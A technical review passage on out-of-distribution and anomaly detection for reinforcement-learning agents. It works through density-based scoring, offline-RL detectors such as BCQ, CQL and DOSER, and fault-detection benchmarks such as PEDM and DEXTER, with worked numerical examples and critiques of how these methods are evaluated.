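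A common alternative for continuous data is to fit a probability density and flag points where it is low. A density is not a probability, however. It is probability per unit of whatever coordinate the data happen to use, and Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how much this matters. If an invertible function f re-expresses a value x in another coordinate, then

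density in the new coordinate = density in the old coordinate ÷ |f′(x)|

where f′(x) is the slope of f. (With several dimensions, the Jacobian determinant, which measures the local change in volume, takes its place.) Stretching a region lowers its density, and squeezing it raises it.

Take a drone propeller whose commanded speed u runs from 0 to 1, with 1 as full speed, and suppose the density of logged commands at speed u is 2u. Under simple conditions, thrust grows with the square of speed and power with the cube, so engineers could record the same commands in any of three ways:

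| Coordinate | Density at 20% speed | Density at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, u | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Thrust, u² | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Power, u³ | 3.3 | 0.83 |

The three logs record the same propeller behavior, one as speed, one as power and one as thrust. A detector scores the slow command as more unusual in the speed log, the fast command as more unusual in the power log, and the two as equally unusual in the thrust log.

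Every density in the table is exact, so a better density model wouldn't help. Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of coordinates can give the points almost any density ranking. Requiring the normal region to hold 95% of the data doesn't help either, because infinitely many regions meet that requirement. For a bell curve, the excluded 5% could be both tails, one tail or a thin slice from the middle. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density-based detection depends on assumptions about what counts as unusual, and that its users should state them.

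Support doesn't have this particular weakness, because a command that cannot occur when expressed as a speed cannot occur when expressed as a power either. Taking the ratio of two densities at the same point also avoids it, because the slope cancels. That can work when the tester has both the logged actions and a new policy's actions. A deployed monitor usually has no examples of future faults, so it has no second density to compare.

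### Sensory and semantic anomalies

Nasvytis and colleagues offer the most widely usable vocabulary so far, which sorts shifts by cause. A *sensory anomaly* changes the observations the agent receives, through E in the formula, but leaves the environment's dynamics, T, alone. A *semantic anomaly* changes T. They call detecting either one *generalised out-of-distribution detection*.

Nasvytis and colleagues adapted these terms from a 2021 survey by Jingkang Yang and colleagues that dealt mainly with labelled data. In that survey, a covariate shift, such as blur, changes the inputs but not the labels, while a semantic shift, such as a new kind of animal, changes the labels too. Transitions have no labels, so Nasvytis and colleagues used observations in place of inputs and dynamics in place of labels.

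In earlier work, Danesh and Fern's *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) distinguished sensor-injected from dynamics-injected anomalies. These terms are clear but don't match the language of other fields. Haider and Roscher's group used OOD for severe disturbances of the decision process itself, which left faults in the observations without a name. In an example from Nasvytis and colleagues, a self-driving car is caught in a hailstorm, and ice interferes with its cameras and makes the road slippery. A good detector should respond to both changes, and a tester needs a separate term for each.

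The analogy with labels is looser than the shared terms imply. A classifier has no correct answer for a photograph of an unknown animal, but a policy facing slightly stronger gravity still has plenty of good actions, which may be the same ones it would have taken anyway. A semantic anomaly therefore need not be harmful.

The two categories also leave out start states and the policy itself. Taking L in Right is neither a sensory nor a semantic anomaly, because the camera and the machine both work as before. The same is true of following the always-R policy on a healthy machine. The scheme, designed for faults in a deployed agent's surroundings, therefore does not cover the unfamiliar actions that cause problems for offline learners.

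Even for deployed agents, the boundary between sensory and semantic shifts depends on how the state is described. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review which uses both categories, gives a switch from day to night as a sensory shift and a change in tyre friction as a semantic one. Wibowo and colleagues would classify constant darkness as a shift in start states, and lighting that changes during the drive as a shift in dynamics. They reserve the observation factor for changes in the camera itself. The review also defines a sensory shift as a change in transition probabilities at run time, and a change in tyre friction would fit that definition too.

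Actions raise a similar difficulty. In environments with a few discrete actions, Danesh and Fern simulate wind by cancelling some of the policy's left or right commands and reinforcing those in the direction of the wind. If the log records the command, the same command now leads to a different next state, so T has changed. If the log records the action as altered by the wind, the dynamics look normal and the policy seems to have changed. Wibowo and colleagues count noise added after the command as a change in dynamics.

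Danesh and Fern note that a sensory anomaly also alters later states, because a policy acting on corrupted readings behaves differently. Some faults from opposite categories also produce the same evidence. If a joint sensor on the parcel arm freezes or the joint's motor seizes, the sensor's reading stays constant whatever the controller commands. A tester who caused the fault knows how to label it, but a detector with only that reading and the commands cannot tell the two apart. It would need more evidence, such as a camera that shows whether the arm is moving.

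## How does offline reinforcement learning detect unfamiliar actions, and how has that detection been scored?

The two-state machine, whose log has no example of L in Right, can show how one wrong value estimate spreads during offline training. Suppose that R in Right earns a reward of 1 at every step, that nothing else earns a reward, and that L in Right jams the machine permanently. With a discount γ of 0.9, staying in Right is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while the true value of L in Right is 0. The value network has no data on L in Right and happens to estimate its value at 12.

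A typical value-based learner moves the value of each logged pair towards a target, which is the reward plus γ times the highest estimated value in the next state. The bad estimate for L therefore raises the targets of pairs that have plenty of data:

| Logged transition | Correct target | Target with L at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| R in Right, then Right | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8 |
| R in Left, then Right | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |

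The finished policy chooses L and jams the machine, because L's estimated value is 12 and R's is 11.8. The error is worse when L's estimate also rises. This can happen in a neural network, which uses the same weights for both actions, so raising R's estimate can raise L's as well. If L's estimate always stays 20% above R's, each round of updates changes R's estimate from v to 1 + 0.9 × 1.2v. Starting from 10, R's estimate climbs to 11.8, 13.7 and 15.8, reaches about 36 after ten rounds and keeps growing, although no policy can earn more than 10.

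This can happen even when the network is unbiased. Suppose a state has ten unseen actions, each truly worth 8, and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 11.1.

### Detectors inside learning algorithms

BCQ, an algorithm from 2019, avoids the error by never evaluating L. It trains a generative model called a variational autoencoder (VAE) on the logged actions. In each state, it draws several candidate actions from the model, adjusts each one slightly and takes the one with the highest value. In Right, a good model generates only R, and the targets return to 10 and 9. The model acts as a detector without producing a score, since any action it does not generate counts as unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues point out that VAEs tend to average distinct behaviours. If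 half the drivers in a log pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action steers the car into the obstacle.

MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, learn the dynamics instead and train the policy partly or wholly on simulated experience. Each fits several networks to the same log. MOReL's "unknown state-action detector" compares the largest distance between any two networks' predicted next states with a threshold. For example, if four networks predict joint angles of 30, 31, 31 and 32 degrees, the largest distance is 2 degrees, while predictions of 12, 25, 31 and 55 degrees give 43. When the simulation reaches a state-action pair classed as unknown, the episode ends with a large penalty.

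MOPO lets the episode continue and subtracts a penalty from the reward. Its usual penalty is the largest spread that any one network predicts for its own next state, so it does not strictly measure disagreement between networks. A wide spread may mean that the machine is erratic there, however much data the log holds. Wang and colleagues criticise ensembles for failing to separate this noise from a lack of data.

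CQL, also from 2020, has no model of behaviour and no threshold. It adds a term to the training loss for each logged state:

log Σ exp Q(s,a) − Q(s, logged action)

Here Q(s,a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions. Minimising the term lowers high values and raises the values of logged actions. The downward pressure on each action's value equals its softmax share, exp Q(s,a) ÷ Σ exp Q, minus its share of the log. In Right, where L has a value of 12 and the other action 10, L has a softmax share of 88% and a log share of zero, so CQL pushes its value down strongly.

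CQL's downward pressure on an action's value would make a poor detection score because it depends on the action's frequency and estimated value, and neither determines whether the action lies within the support. If the network had estimated L's value at 5, L's softmax share would be below 1% and CQL would barely lower its value, though the action would be just as unfamiliar. In Left, the correct values are 9 for R and 8.1 for L, which give R a softmax share of 71%, although R makes up only 10% of the log. CQL therefore lowers the value of R, the better action, even though the log contains 90 examples of it.

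### Ranking by return

Researchers usually compare these algorithms on *D4RL* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a collection of fixed logs from mazes, simulated robots, traffic and driving. In its best-known tasks, simulated bodies such as HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d have to run. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the logs for each body, including an "expert" log from a fully trained policy and a "medium" log from one with about a third of the expert's performance. Researchers train a policy on a log, run it in the simulator and report its return, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

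The return is a sensible way to compare policies, but it reflects everything else in the algorithm as well as its detector. robomimic, a software library for robot learning, reports 46.8 for BCQ and 46.7 for CQL on HalfCheetah's medium log, even though CQL never identifies unfamiliar actions. On the log that mixes medium and expert data, BCQ leads by 89.9 to 77.6. The library's maintainers suspect that a newer simulator version, which has nothing to do with detection, explains why some of their HalfCheetah results differ from published ones.

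Wang and colleagues' own algorithm, DOSER, gives a cleaner demonstration, because they varied the treatment of flagged actions while keeping the detector and its settings fixed. These are average scores over the same nine logs:

| Algorithm | Average score |
|---|---|
| DOSER, penalising every flagged action | 91.6 |
| DOSER, penalising only those judged detrimental | 92.1 |
| DOSER, also rewarding those judged beneficial | 93.2 |
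| A2PR, which uses a VAE | 93.0 |

The average changes by 1.6 points when the detector stays the same, but by only 0.2 between DOSER and A2PR, which model behaviour differently. Four training runs per log are too few to draw firm conclusions from either gap, but inferring detection quality from the last column would be misleading.

Tuning for return can even favour a detector that raises many false alarms. On the mixed medium and expert logs for HalfCheetah and Hopper, DOSER sets its threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores on the training data, so one logged action in five counts as unfamiliar. The policy still does well, perhaps because extra caution does little harm when the log already contains expert behaviour.

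A simulator allows a more direct test of ensembles. A researcher can place the simulated robot in a logged state, carry out a proposed action and measure how far the true next state is from the predicted one. A useful uncertainty score should be high where that error is large. Wang and colleagues added a five-network ensemble to DOSER, to override its assessment of an action when the networks' predictions disagreed too much. Fewer than 5% of actions exceeded the limit on disagreement, and returns on HalfCheetah hardly changed. They suggest that either the dynamics model already generalises well or five networks are too few to reveal its errors. The returns are consistent with both explanations, but comparing the ensemble's disagreement with the true error would distinguish between them.

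### How DOSER scores and sorts actions

DOSER computes its reconstruction errors with a diffusion model, a network trained to recover clean data from noisy data. DOSER adds a random level of noise to the proposed action, then gives the network the noisy action, the state and the noise level. The score is the distance between the network's output and the original action.

Suppose the logged commands in some state are −1 or +1, in equal numbers. An ideal network returns the average of the clean commands that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is. The example below compares a logged command, 1, with a command of 0, which nobody logged:

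| Noise level | Command | After adding noise | Network's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a little noise, the detector handles two separate behaviours that a VAE might blur together. With a lot of noise, the network can only predict the overall average, and the unlogged command looks more normal than the logged one. DOSER draws noise levels between 0.02 and 80, with a median of 0.5, so most are moderate. Wang and colleagues note that combining several draws makes the score more robust.

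If an action's score exceeds the percentile threshold, a learned dynamics model predicts the next state, and a second diffusion model scores that state in the same way. DOSER also draws ten actions from its model of the logged behaviour, picks the one with the highest estimated value and predicts the state it would lead to. It classes the unfamiliar action as *beneficial* if the action's predicted next state is familiar and has at least as high a value as the state predicted for the sampled action, and as *detrimental* otherwise.

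Training pulls the value of a detrimental action towards the lowest value possible in the task, which is −366 for HalfCheetah. For a beneficial action, the target is

0.9 × (value of the best familiar action + difference between the two next states' values)

DOSER's "encouragement" of unfamiliar actions is fairly cautious. If the familiar action is worth 48 and the unfamiliar one leads to a state worth 5 more, the target is 0.9 × 53 = 47.7, slightly less than 48. When values are positive, the bonus makes the unfamiliar action look better only if the difference exceeds a ninth of the familiar action's value.

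Wang and colleagues check the sorting by showing that actions judged beneficial have higher estimated values than those judged detrimental. This is weak evidence, because the algorithm used estimated values to sort them. In a more informative experiment, they replaced the dynamics model, normally trained for 100,000 steps, with versions saved after 10,000 and 20,000 steps. Returns fell, and on HalfCheetah's medium-replay log, sorting with a poorly trained model could give lower returns than penalising every flagged action. The sorting therefore depends on good predictions for actions outside the log, which are the hardest to guarantee.

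The theory in the paper also makes detection errors costly. It bounds the error in the learned values by an expression that includes

γ ÷ (1−γ) × Q_max × C₂ × ε

where Q_max is the largest possible value, ε is the detector's probability of misclassifying a pair, and C₂ is an unspecified constant. At the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments, the first factor is 99. If C₂ is 1, an error rate of just 1% allows the values to be off by nearly Q_max, which is no useful guarantee. A threshold at the 99th percentile already misclassifies about 1% of logged actions, before counting any misses.

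### Adding noise to logged actions

DOSER is unusual among offline learning algorithms because its detector was also tested separately from the policy. In a toy task, an agent walks along a line towards a target, and coloured maps show which steps each detector flags as unfamiliar. DOSER's map matches the logged region well, and better than the maps from an ensemble, dropout and a VAE. But the ensemble's five networks predict the agent's next position, which in this simple task is presumably the old position plus the step, so they can all be right about a step that isn't in the logged data. The test counts their agreement as a failure, even though it would be useful to a learner that relies on the dynamics model.

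For a numerical test, Wang and colleagues took 5,000 logged state-action pairs from D4RL and made an OOD copy of each by adding Gaussian noise to the action. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on ID data. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of noisy actions caught:

| Noise scale | Noisy actions caught | Logged actions flagged | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
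|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,910 | 43 | 0.985 | 0.582 | 0.9637 |
| 1.0 | 4,832 | 43 | 0.991 | 0.966 | 0.9980 |
| 5.0 | 5,000 | 43 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.0000 |

The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall as 2PR ÷ (P + R). For a noise scale of 1.0 it reports 0.9876, but the counts give 2 × 4,832 ÷ (2 × 4,832 + 43 + 168) = 0.9786, so two digits seem to be swapped. The other two F1 scores are correct, and the error doesn't affect the conclusions.

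In the first row, the detector misses 42% of the noisy actions at the chosen threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.96. Its high precision depends on the test having equal numbers of noisy and logged actions. If only one action in a hundred were noisy, the same detector would correctly flag 0.58% of all actions and wrongly flag 0.85%, for a precision of about 41%.

The labels raise a further problem, since a much simpler detector might do as well. In Kallinteris's *Expert*, a HalfCheetah log from the dataset library Minari, an action consists of six numbers, each between −1 and 1. Noise can push them outside those limits, where no legal command can lie. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they cut the noisy actions back to the limits, or which robot the actions came from. If they used HalfCheetah and didn't clip, a rule that flags any number outside the range would catch the following shares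 without a single false alarm:

| Noise scale | All six commands at 0 before noise | All six at a limit before noise | DOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 98% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 99% | 97% |
| 5.0 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |

Real commands lie between the first two columns. At a noise scale of 5.0, each of a command's six numbers has only about a 16% chance of staying in range, and all six stay in range about once in 60,000 actions. A detector could then separate nearly all the noisy actions by checking the range, so the perfect AUROC in that row would be almost no evidence that DOSER has learned the logged behaviour. Clipping would remove this shortcut, but it would leave most of the commands exactly at a limit, which may also be easy to spot.

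When the added noise is weak, some noisy actions may be ordinary, so a miss could be a failure of the detector or a wrong label. Suppose the logged commands vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of six dimensions. Adding independent noise of the same size raises the standard deviation to 0.71, and the two groups overlap so much that even an ideal detector would have an AUROC of only 0.79. DOSER's AUROC of 0.9637 suggests that the actual commands varied less than this or that many noisy ones left the legal range.

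Wang and colleagues also ran DOSER's detector on KDDCUP, a set of network connection records used for intrusion detection; KDDCUP-Rev, a variant of it; and Arrhythmia, a set of heart recordings. Its F1 scores were 0.990, 0.931 and 0.955. The best competing scores, which they copied from earlier papers, were 0.984, 0.989 and 0.520, so DOSER trailed only on KDDCUP-Rev. One advantage of these tests is that other researchers chose the labels. But the records contain no actions or policy, so the tests can't show whether a detector recognises an action that is unfamiliar in one state and routine in another.

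### When the OOD dataset contains the ID dataset

Another of DOSER's tests treats one D4RL log as ID and a second log from the same simulated body as OOD. For HalfCheetah, the ID log is medium and the OOD log is medium-expert. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes medium-expert as a 50-50 split of medium and expert data, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats D4RL's own description of equal amounts of expert and suboptimal data. Half of the supposedly OOD items are therefore the same kind of data as the ID items.

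No detector can overcome this. In half of the random pairs behind the AUROC, the OOD item comes from the medium policy, and the comparison is then between two draws from the same distribution, which each win half the time. In the other half, the OOD item comes from the expert. If A is the AUROC for expert against medium data, then

AUROC = ½ × ½ + ½ × A = 0.25 + 0.5A

Even a detector that separates the expert data perfectly (A = 1) scores 0.75. More generally, if a share q of the OOD set comes from the ID distribution, the highest possible score is 1 − q/2. Contamination in the image set SSB-hard lowered its highest possible score in the same way, to about 0.79.

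The FPR95 is much worse. To catch 95% of the OOD set, a perfect detector must flag all of the expert half and 90% of the medium half. It then also flags 90% of the ID data, which is only slightly better than the 95% expected from guessing.

Wang and colleagues report no AUROC for this pair. They plot the reconstruction errors and describe the OOD errors as clearly larger, with a heavier tail. One would expect a heavier tail if half the items labelled OOD were actually ordinary. The plots are therefore consistent with a good detector, but the label "OOD" is wrong for about half the points that carry it.

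The other two pairs also overlap, though the amount is harder to calculate. For Walker2d, the ID log is medium-replay and the OOD log is medium. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes medium-replay as the full record of an agent's training, from random behaviour to intermediate competence, so its later part probably resembles the medium policy's behaviour. For Hopper, medium-expert is ID and medium-replay is OOD, so medium-level behaviour may appear in both logs. These labels are defensible if OOD means "from a different process", but much less so if it means "not covered by the log".

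### Other labels for unfamiliar data

Two other papers measure something different under the same name. *LRT-Diffusion* (Sun and Cheng, 2026) reports how often a policy's own actions fall outside the dataset. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) tests whether a detector can tell two sources of experience apart.

| Work | What it scores | What counts as OOD | Reported number |
|---|---|---|---|
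| Wang and colleagues | An action in its state | A logged action plus noise | AUROC, precision, recall |
| Sun and Cheng | A policy's action in its state | An action far from those logged in similar states | Share of actions flagged |
| Barkley and colleagues | A whole transition | Data from another task, policy or training run | AUROC |

Sun and Cheng's method generates actions with two diffusion models in one network. One learns from all the logged actions and the other from the 20% with the greatest estimated advantage over the usual action in their state. At each generation step, the method moves towards the second model only if the accumulated evidence favours it. To measure OOD actions, Sun and Cheng find the 50 logged states nearest to the current one and flag the policy's action if its distance from the actions logged in those states exceeds the 95th percentile.

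The resulting rate depends on the current state, which a fair measure for actions needs. But it describes the policy and doesn't test a detector, because the nearest-neighbour rule itself supplies the labels. Nobody checks whether the flagged actions have unreliable values. Set beside return, the rate shows no consistent relation to how well a policy performs:

| Log | Return with evidence gate | Flagged | Return with value guidance | Flagged |
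|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 558 | 1.1% | 598 | 13.1% |
| Hopper medium | 744 | 9.2% | 1,176 | 9.3% |
| Walker2d medium | 568 | 10.8% | 2,282 | 5.3% |

Value guidance, the common alternative, pushes each action towards higher estimated value. On the first log, it chooses actions outside the data about twelve times as often as the gate and earns a similar return, given the large variation between runs. On Hopper, the two methods leave the data at the same rate but earn different returns. On Walker2d, the policy that stays closer to the data earns four times as much. Each row uses the settings with the highest return, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods would perform if they were tuned to be equally cautious.

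Barkley and colleagues score the observation, action, next observation and reward together. Their statistic divides the squared slope of the log density by its curvature, both of which a diffusion model can estimate. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, it reduces to the squared distance from the centre divided by dσ². In 100 dimensions, typical draws score about 1, give or take 0.14. The centre scores 0, so it looks abnormal even though the density is highest there. The method then measures how unusual each score is compared with scores from in-distribution data.

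On the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated bodies, the AUROC was 1.000 for all ten comparisons. Some compared tasks with the same dynamics but different rewards, such as a humanoid that stands and one that walks, and others compared two policies trained for the same task from different random seeds. Telling those two policies apart counts as a success under the "different process" definition, but on a deployed robot the same detector could raise an alarm every time engineers retrained a good controller.

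The perfect scores also suggest that these comparisons are easy. In Barkley and colleagues' image tests, the same method had an AUROC of 0.477 when distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, slightly worse than guessing, though its underlying model was trained on photographs of faces. They describe the control tests as sanity checks rather than a competitive benchmark.

Barkley and colleagues' results on D4RL are more varied. Their detector separated most pairs of Hopper and Walker2d logs almost perfectly but had more trouble with the four-legged Ant, especially in separating medium from expert data. It generally did worse when trained on medium-replay, the most diverse log. They suggest that this log blurs the boundary because it mixes inconsistent behaviour from many stages of training. They left out medium-expert, so the 0.75 ceiling does not apply to their results.

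Scoring whole transitions also limits where the detector can help. When an offline learner proposes a new action, the log contains neither the next observation nor the reward that would have followed. A dynamics model would have to predict both, and the detector would then be scoring predictions about an action outside that model's training data.

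## What have benchmarks for deployed agents tested, and what did they find?

A monitor on a deployed agent receives the outcome of each action one step later, as the next observation, so it doesn't have to predict outcomes that nobody recorded. Labels are also easier to get, since a researcher can deliberately break a simulated machine and record the step at which it broke. Four test suites published between 2021 and 2024 rely on deliberate changes of this kind, and later papers have reused many of their tasks and faults.

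### Altered physics in Cartpole, Pendulum and Pong

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro used three standard tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart (Cartpole), swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there (Pendulum), and playing the video game Pong from images. In Cartpole, they changed one physical property at a time, such as gravity or the pole's length, to between a tenth and ten times its original value. In Pendulum, the range was a twentieth to twenty times. In Pong, they kept the rules the same and degraded the images with noise, blur or coarse pixels. Each version is altered from the first step, so the suite can't measure how long a detector takes to detect a change that begins partway through an episode.

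All three detectors use the spread of repeated estimates from the agent's network, as Sedlmeier and colleagues had done. One uses dropout, another uses DropConnect, which disables random connections in the network, and the third uses an ensemble of separately trained networks. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested the detectors on versions in which the trained agent failed, and concluded that ensembles work best overall.

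The main results overstate performance because they give the best of five trials. The ensemble's top AUROC in Cartpole is 0.993, with a pole four times the normal length, but its average over the five trials is 0.883. DropConnect reaches 0.992 under eightfold gravity, with an average of 0.824 and a low of 0.693. Reporting the best trial also favours detectors whose results vary more. If results are normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

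The detectors were also tested on different versions of Cartpole, probably because each detector is part of its agent's network and the agents failed on different versions. The ensemble and DropConnect share only the long-pole version, on which they averaged 0.883 and 0.880. These results give no reason to prefer either, although the ensemble was somewhat more consistent.

No detector averaged above 0.69 on any reported version of Pendulum, even with five times the normal gravity. One likely reason is that the detectors' scores depend only on the current state. A pendulum under the wrong gravity can still pass through familiar positions and speeds, where nothing would raise the network's uncertainty.

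### Faults that begin during an episode

The suite by Danesh and Fern starts each test episode normally and switches to a faulty environment at a random step. It covers seven environments: Cartpole, the two-link pendulum Acrobot, the spacecraft task LunarLander, and four simulated bodies that have to run or walk. For each environment, the researchers recorded 10,000 normal trajectories and 1,000 for each of eight faults. Four faults alter the sensor readings by adding noise, setting them to zero, multiplying them by a constant or making them drift slowly. The other four change the dynamics through wind from the left, wind from the right, different gravity or altered body parts.

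Danesh and Fern avoided faults that made the agent crash almost immediately. A crash is easy to detect, and by then a warning is useless. The faults they kept lower the agent's reward but let it keep working, which makes the test harder and more relevant.

Their main detector, the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), predicts a range of possible next values for each observed quantity from past values. Five such models each draw eight predictions, and the anomaly score is the average absolute difference between these 40 predictions and the actual observation. RIQN doesn't receive the agent's action, so it has to infer what the agent is trying to do from past observations.

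When predicting one step ahead, RIQN detected sensor faults with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in six of the seven environments. Its AUROC on dynamics faults was between 0.78 and 0.87. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead improved detection of slow sensor drift, which barely shows in a single step, but made it harder to detect a sensor that had shut down.

RIQN's first alarm came on average 2.6 to 7.3 steps after onset, but it also raised alarms on 7% to 17% of normal steps, a rate Danesh and Fern consider far too high for practical use. The false alarms also make the short delays less impressive, because a detector that raised alarms at random on 10% of steps would, on average, raise its first one at the tenth step.

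Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. RIQN's average over all eight faults in LunarLander should be 0.91, midway between its averages for the two groups of four, but another table in the paper gives 0.86 for what appears to be the same detector. A random forest is the weakest method overall, yet on sensor faults in Walker2D it scores 0.996 and RIQN only 0.74, the opposite of the pattern everywhere else.

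### PEDM: comparing a command with its result

The next suite came with a detector that does use the action, called PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model). Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) introduced both in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, arguing that earlier tests had focused too much on sensor noise and too little on changes in how the environment responds.

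PEDM trains on 90% of the data from 50 normal episodes of the trained policy. Its five neural networks each learn from a different random resample of that data. Given the current state and action, each network predicts a mean and a variance for every quantity in the next state. At each step of deployment, PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all, and compares each one with the state that actually follows. The smallest mean squared error is the anomaly score.

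Suppose a command should move a robot arm's joint from 30 to 32 degrees, and the predictions lie between 31.7 and 32.3. If the healthy joint stops at 32.1, some prediction is almost certainly very close and the score is near zero. If a sticking motor leaves the joint at 30.5, the closest prediction is 1.2 degrees off and the score is 1.2² = 1.44. One good prediction is enough for a transition to pass, which suits a machine that can behave normally in several ways.

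Haider and colleagues also tested the variance of the 1,000 predictions as the score. On severe faults, it had an AUROC of 0.49 in Cartpole and 0.48 in Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target. The prediction error had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.89. They suspect that the networks are overconfident and make similar mistakes, which would be a problem for offline methods such as MOReL that rely on disagreement.

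The suite has four tasks: Cartpole, HalfCheetah, Reacher and Pusher, where an arm pushes an object. Each has five faults. The simulator multiplies the action by a constant, adds an offset or noise to it, changes the mass of the body or applies an outside force. Minor faults change the original values by about 1% and severe ones by up to 100%. Every step before the random onset counts as ID and every later step as OOD. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over the five faults:

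| Detector | Cartpole, minor | Cartpole, severe | HalfCheetah, severe | Pusher, severe | Reacher, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| RIQN | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Nearest neighbours, with actions | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PEDM | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

PEDM's lead is clearest in Cartpole, where severe faults reduce the policy's reward by only 2%. The policy corrects the errors and keeps the pole in familiar positions, so a detector that uses only states has little evidence of a fault. PEDM can still detect that each push had the wrong effect. But on HalfCheetah, a simple search for the nearest recorded transitions does just as well.

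The AUROCs far below 0.5 come from how the test labels time steps. In a Cartpole episode, the cart settles briefly and then stays almost still. The settling phase makes up little of the training data, so density-based detectors give it high anomaly scores. But it usually comes before the fault begins, so the test labels it ID. These detectors therefore rank many normal steps as more anomalous than the faulty ones, which pushes the AUROC below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

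Haider and colleagues accept that PEDM misses minor faults, since these hardly change the policy's reward, but they are less satisfied with its threshold. Setting the threshold at the highest score in the normal validation data gave an F1 score of 0.92 in Cartpole but only 0.60 in HalfCheetah, where using the average validation score instead raised F1 to 0.83. HalfCheetah's episodes are five times as long, so its validation data contain more scores that are high by chance.

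They also ran PEDM on Danesh and Fern's sensor faults, where it did better than RIQN's published results in three environments and worse in four. They could not reproduce the RIQN results. For sensor faults in LunarLander, they copied a RIQN figure of 0.91, but the figure in Danesh and Fern's table is 1.00, perhaps because the two come from different versions of the paper. The comparison is weak evidence about which detector is better.

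### Noise that changes only its pattern over time

Nasvytis and colleagues objected that all these suites use faults that show up within a single step or don't vary over time. Their own tests use persistent errors like those of the faulty sensor described earlier. At a random step, independent noise gives way to correlated noise of the same size:

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where Yₜ is the noise at step t, φ sets how much of the last value carries over, and εₜ is a fresh random error. A second version, called two-step correlation, uses Yₜ₋₂ in place of Yₜ₋₁. Their illustrations set φ to 0.95.

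The noise enters in one of three places. In ARTS (autoregressive time series), there is no machine, and the agent observes only a single stream of noise. In ARNO (autoregressive noised observation), the simulator adds the noise to what the agent observes, as a faulty sensor would. In ARNS (autoregressive noised state), the simulator adds the noise to the state before computing the next one, which changes the dynamics. ARNO covers Cartpole, Acrobot and Reacher. ARNS leaves out Acrobot because adding noise to its state tended to increase the agent's reward.

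Nasvytis and colleagues set the noise levels by lost reward, so "strong" means a similar loss in different tasks. They trained agents with independent noise of various sizes and compared them with an agent trained without noise. Light noise reduces reward by about 1%, medium noise by 25% and strong noise by 50%. However, these losses describe the noisy conditions before the onset and don't show how much harm comes from the change in correlation that a detector has to find.

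PEDM should do no better than chance on ARTS, which means an AUROC of 0.5. During training, each noise value is unrelated to the last, so PEDM learns to spread its 1,000 predictions over the whole range of the noise. After the onset, each value still falls within that range, so the nearest prediction is as close as before. PEDM scored 0.51 with one-step correlation and 0.50 with two-step correlation.

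Nasvytis and colleagues' DEXTER works on windows of ten observations. For each quantity in the state, a software library computes many statistics, such as the number of peaks, the median, the correlation between successive values and the strength of different frequencies. These are then scored by an *isolation forest*, a set of random trees built by repeatedly picking a statistic and splitting the training windows at a random value. A window unlike the others tends to end up alone after few splits. Among the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, for instance, a random cut between the smallest and largest separates 5.0 from the rest 95% of the time, while isolating 1.1 always takes at least two cuts. DEXTER has one forest for each quantity and averages their scores.

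It had the highest AUROC in both ARTS settings, 17 of 18 ARNO settings and 11 of 12 ARNS settings. Its AUROC on Reacher in ARNS was still poor, between 0.51 and 0.70.

### How the ranking reverses

Nasvytis and colleagues also ran both detectors on the faults from the PEDM paper, and severe faults reversed the order:

| Test | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
| ARTS, one-step correlation | 0.51 | 0.89 |
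| ARNO, Cartpole, strong noise, one-step | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| ARNO, Reacher, light noise, one-step | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Cartpole, action multiplied, minor | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Cartpole, action offset, severe | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Cartpole, outside force, severe | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The alarm times differ just as much. Both detectors add up their scores over time to decide when to raise an alarm. With one-step correlation in ARTS, DEXTER raised an alarm after about 20 steps, while PEDM raised none before the episode ended at step 200. With the severe action offset, PEDM raised an alarm after about one step and DEXTER after 53. The fault must fill much of DEXTER's window before DEXTER can detect it, and DEXTER doesn't compare actions with their results.

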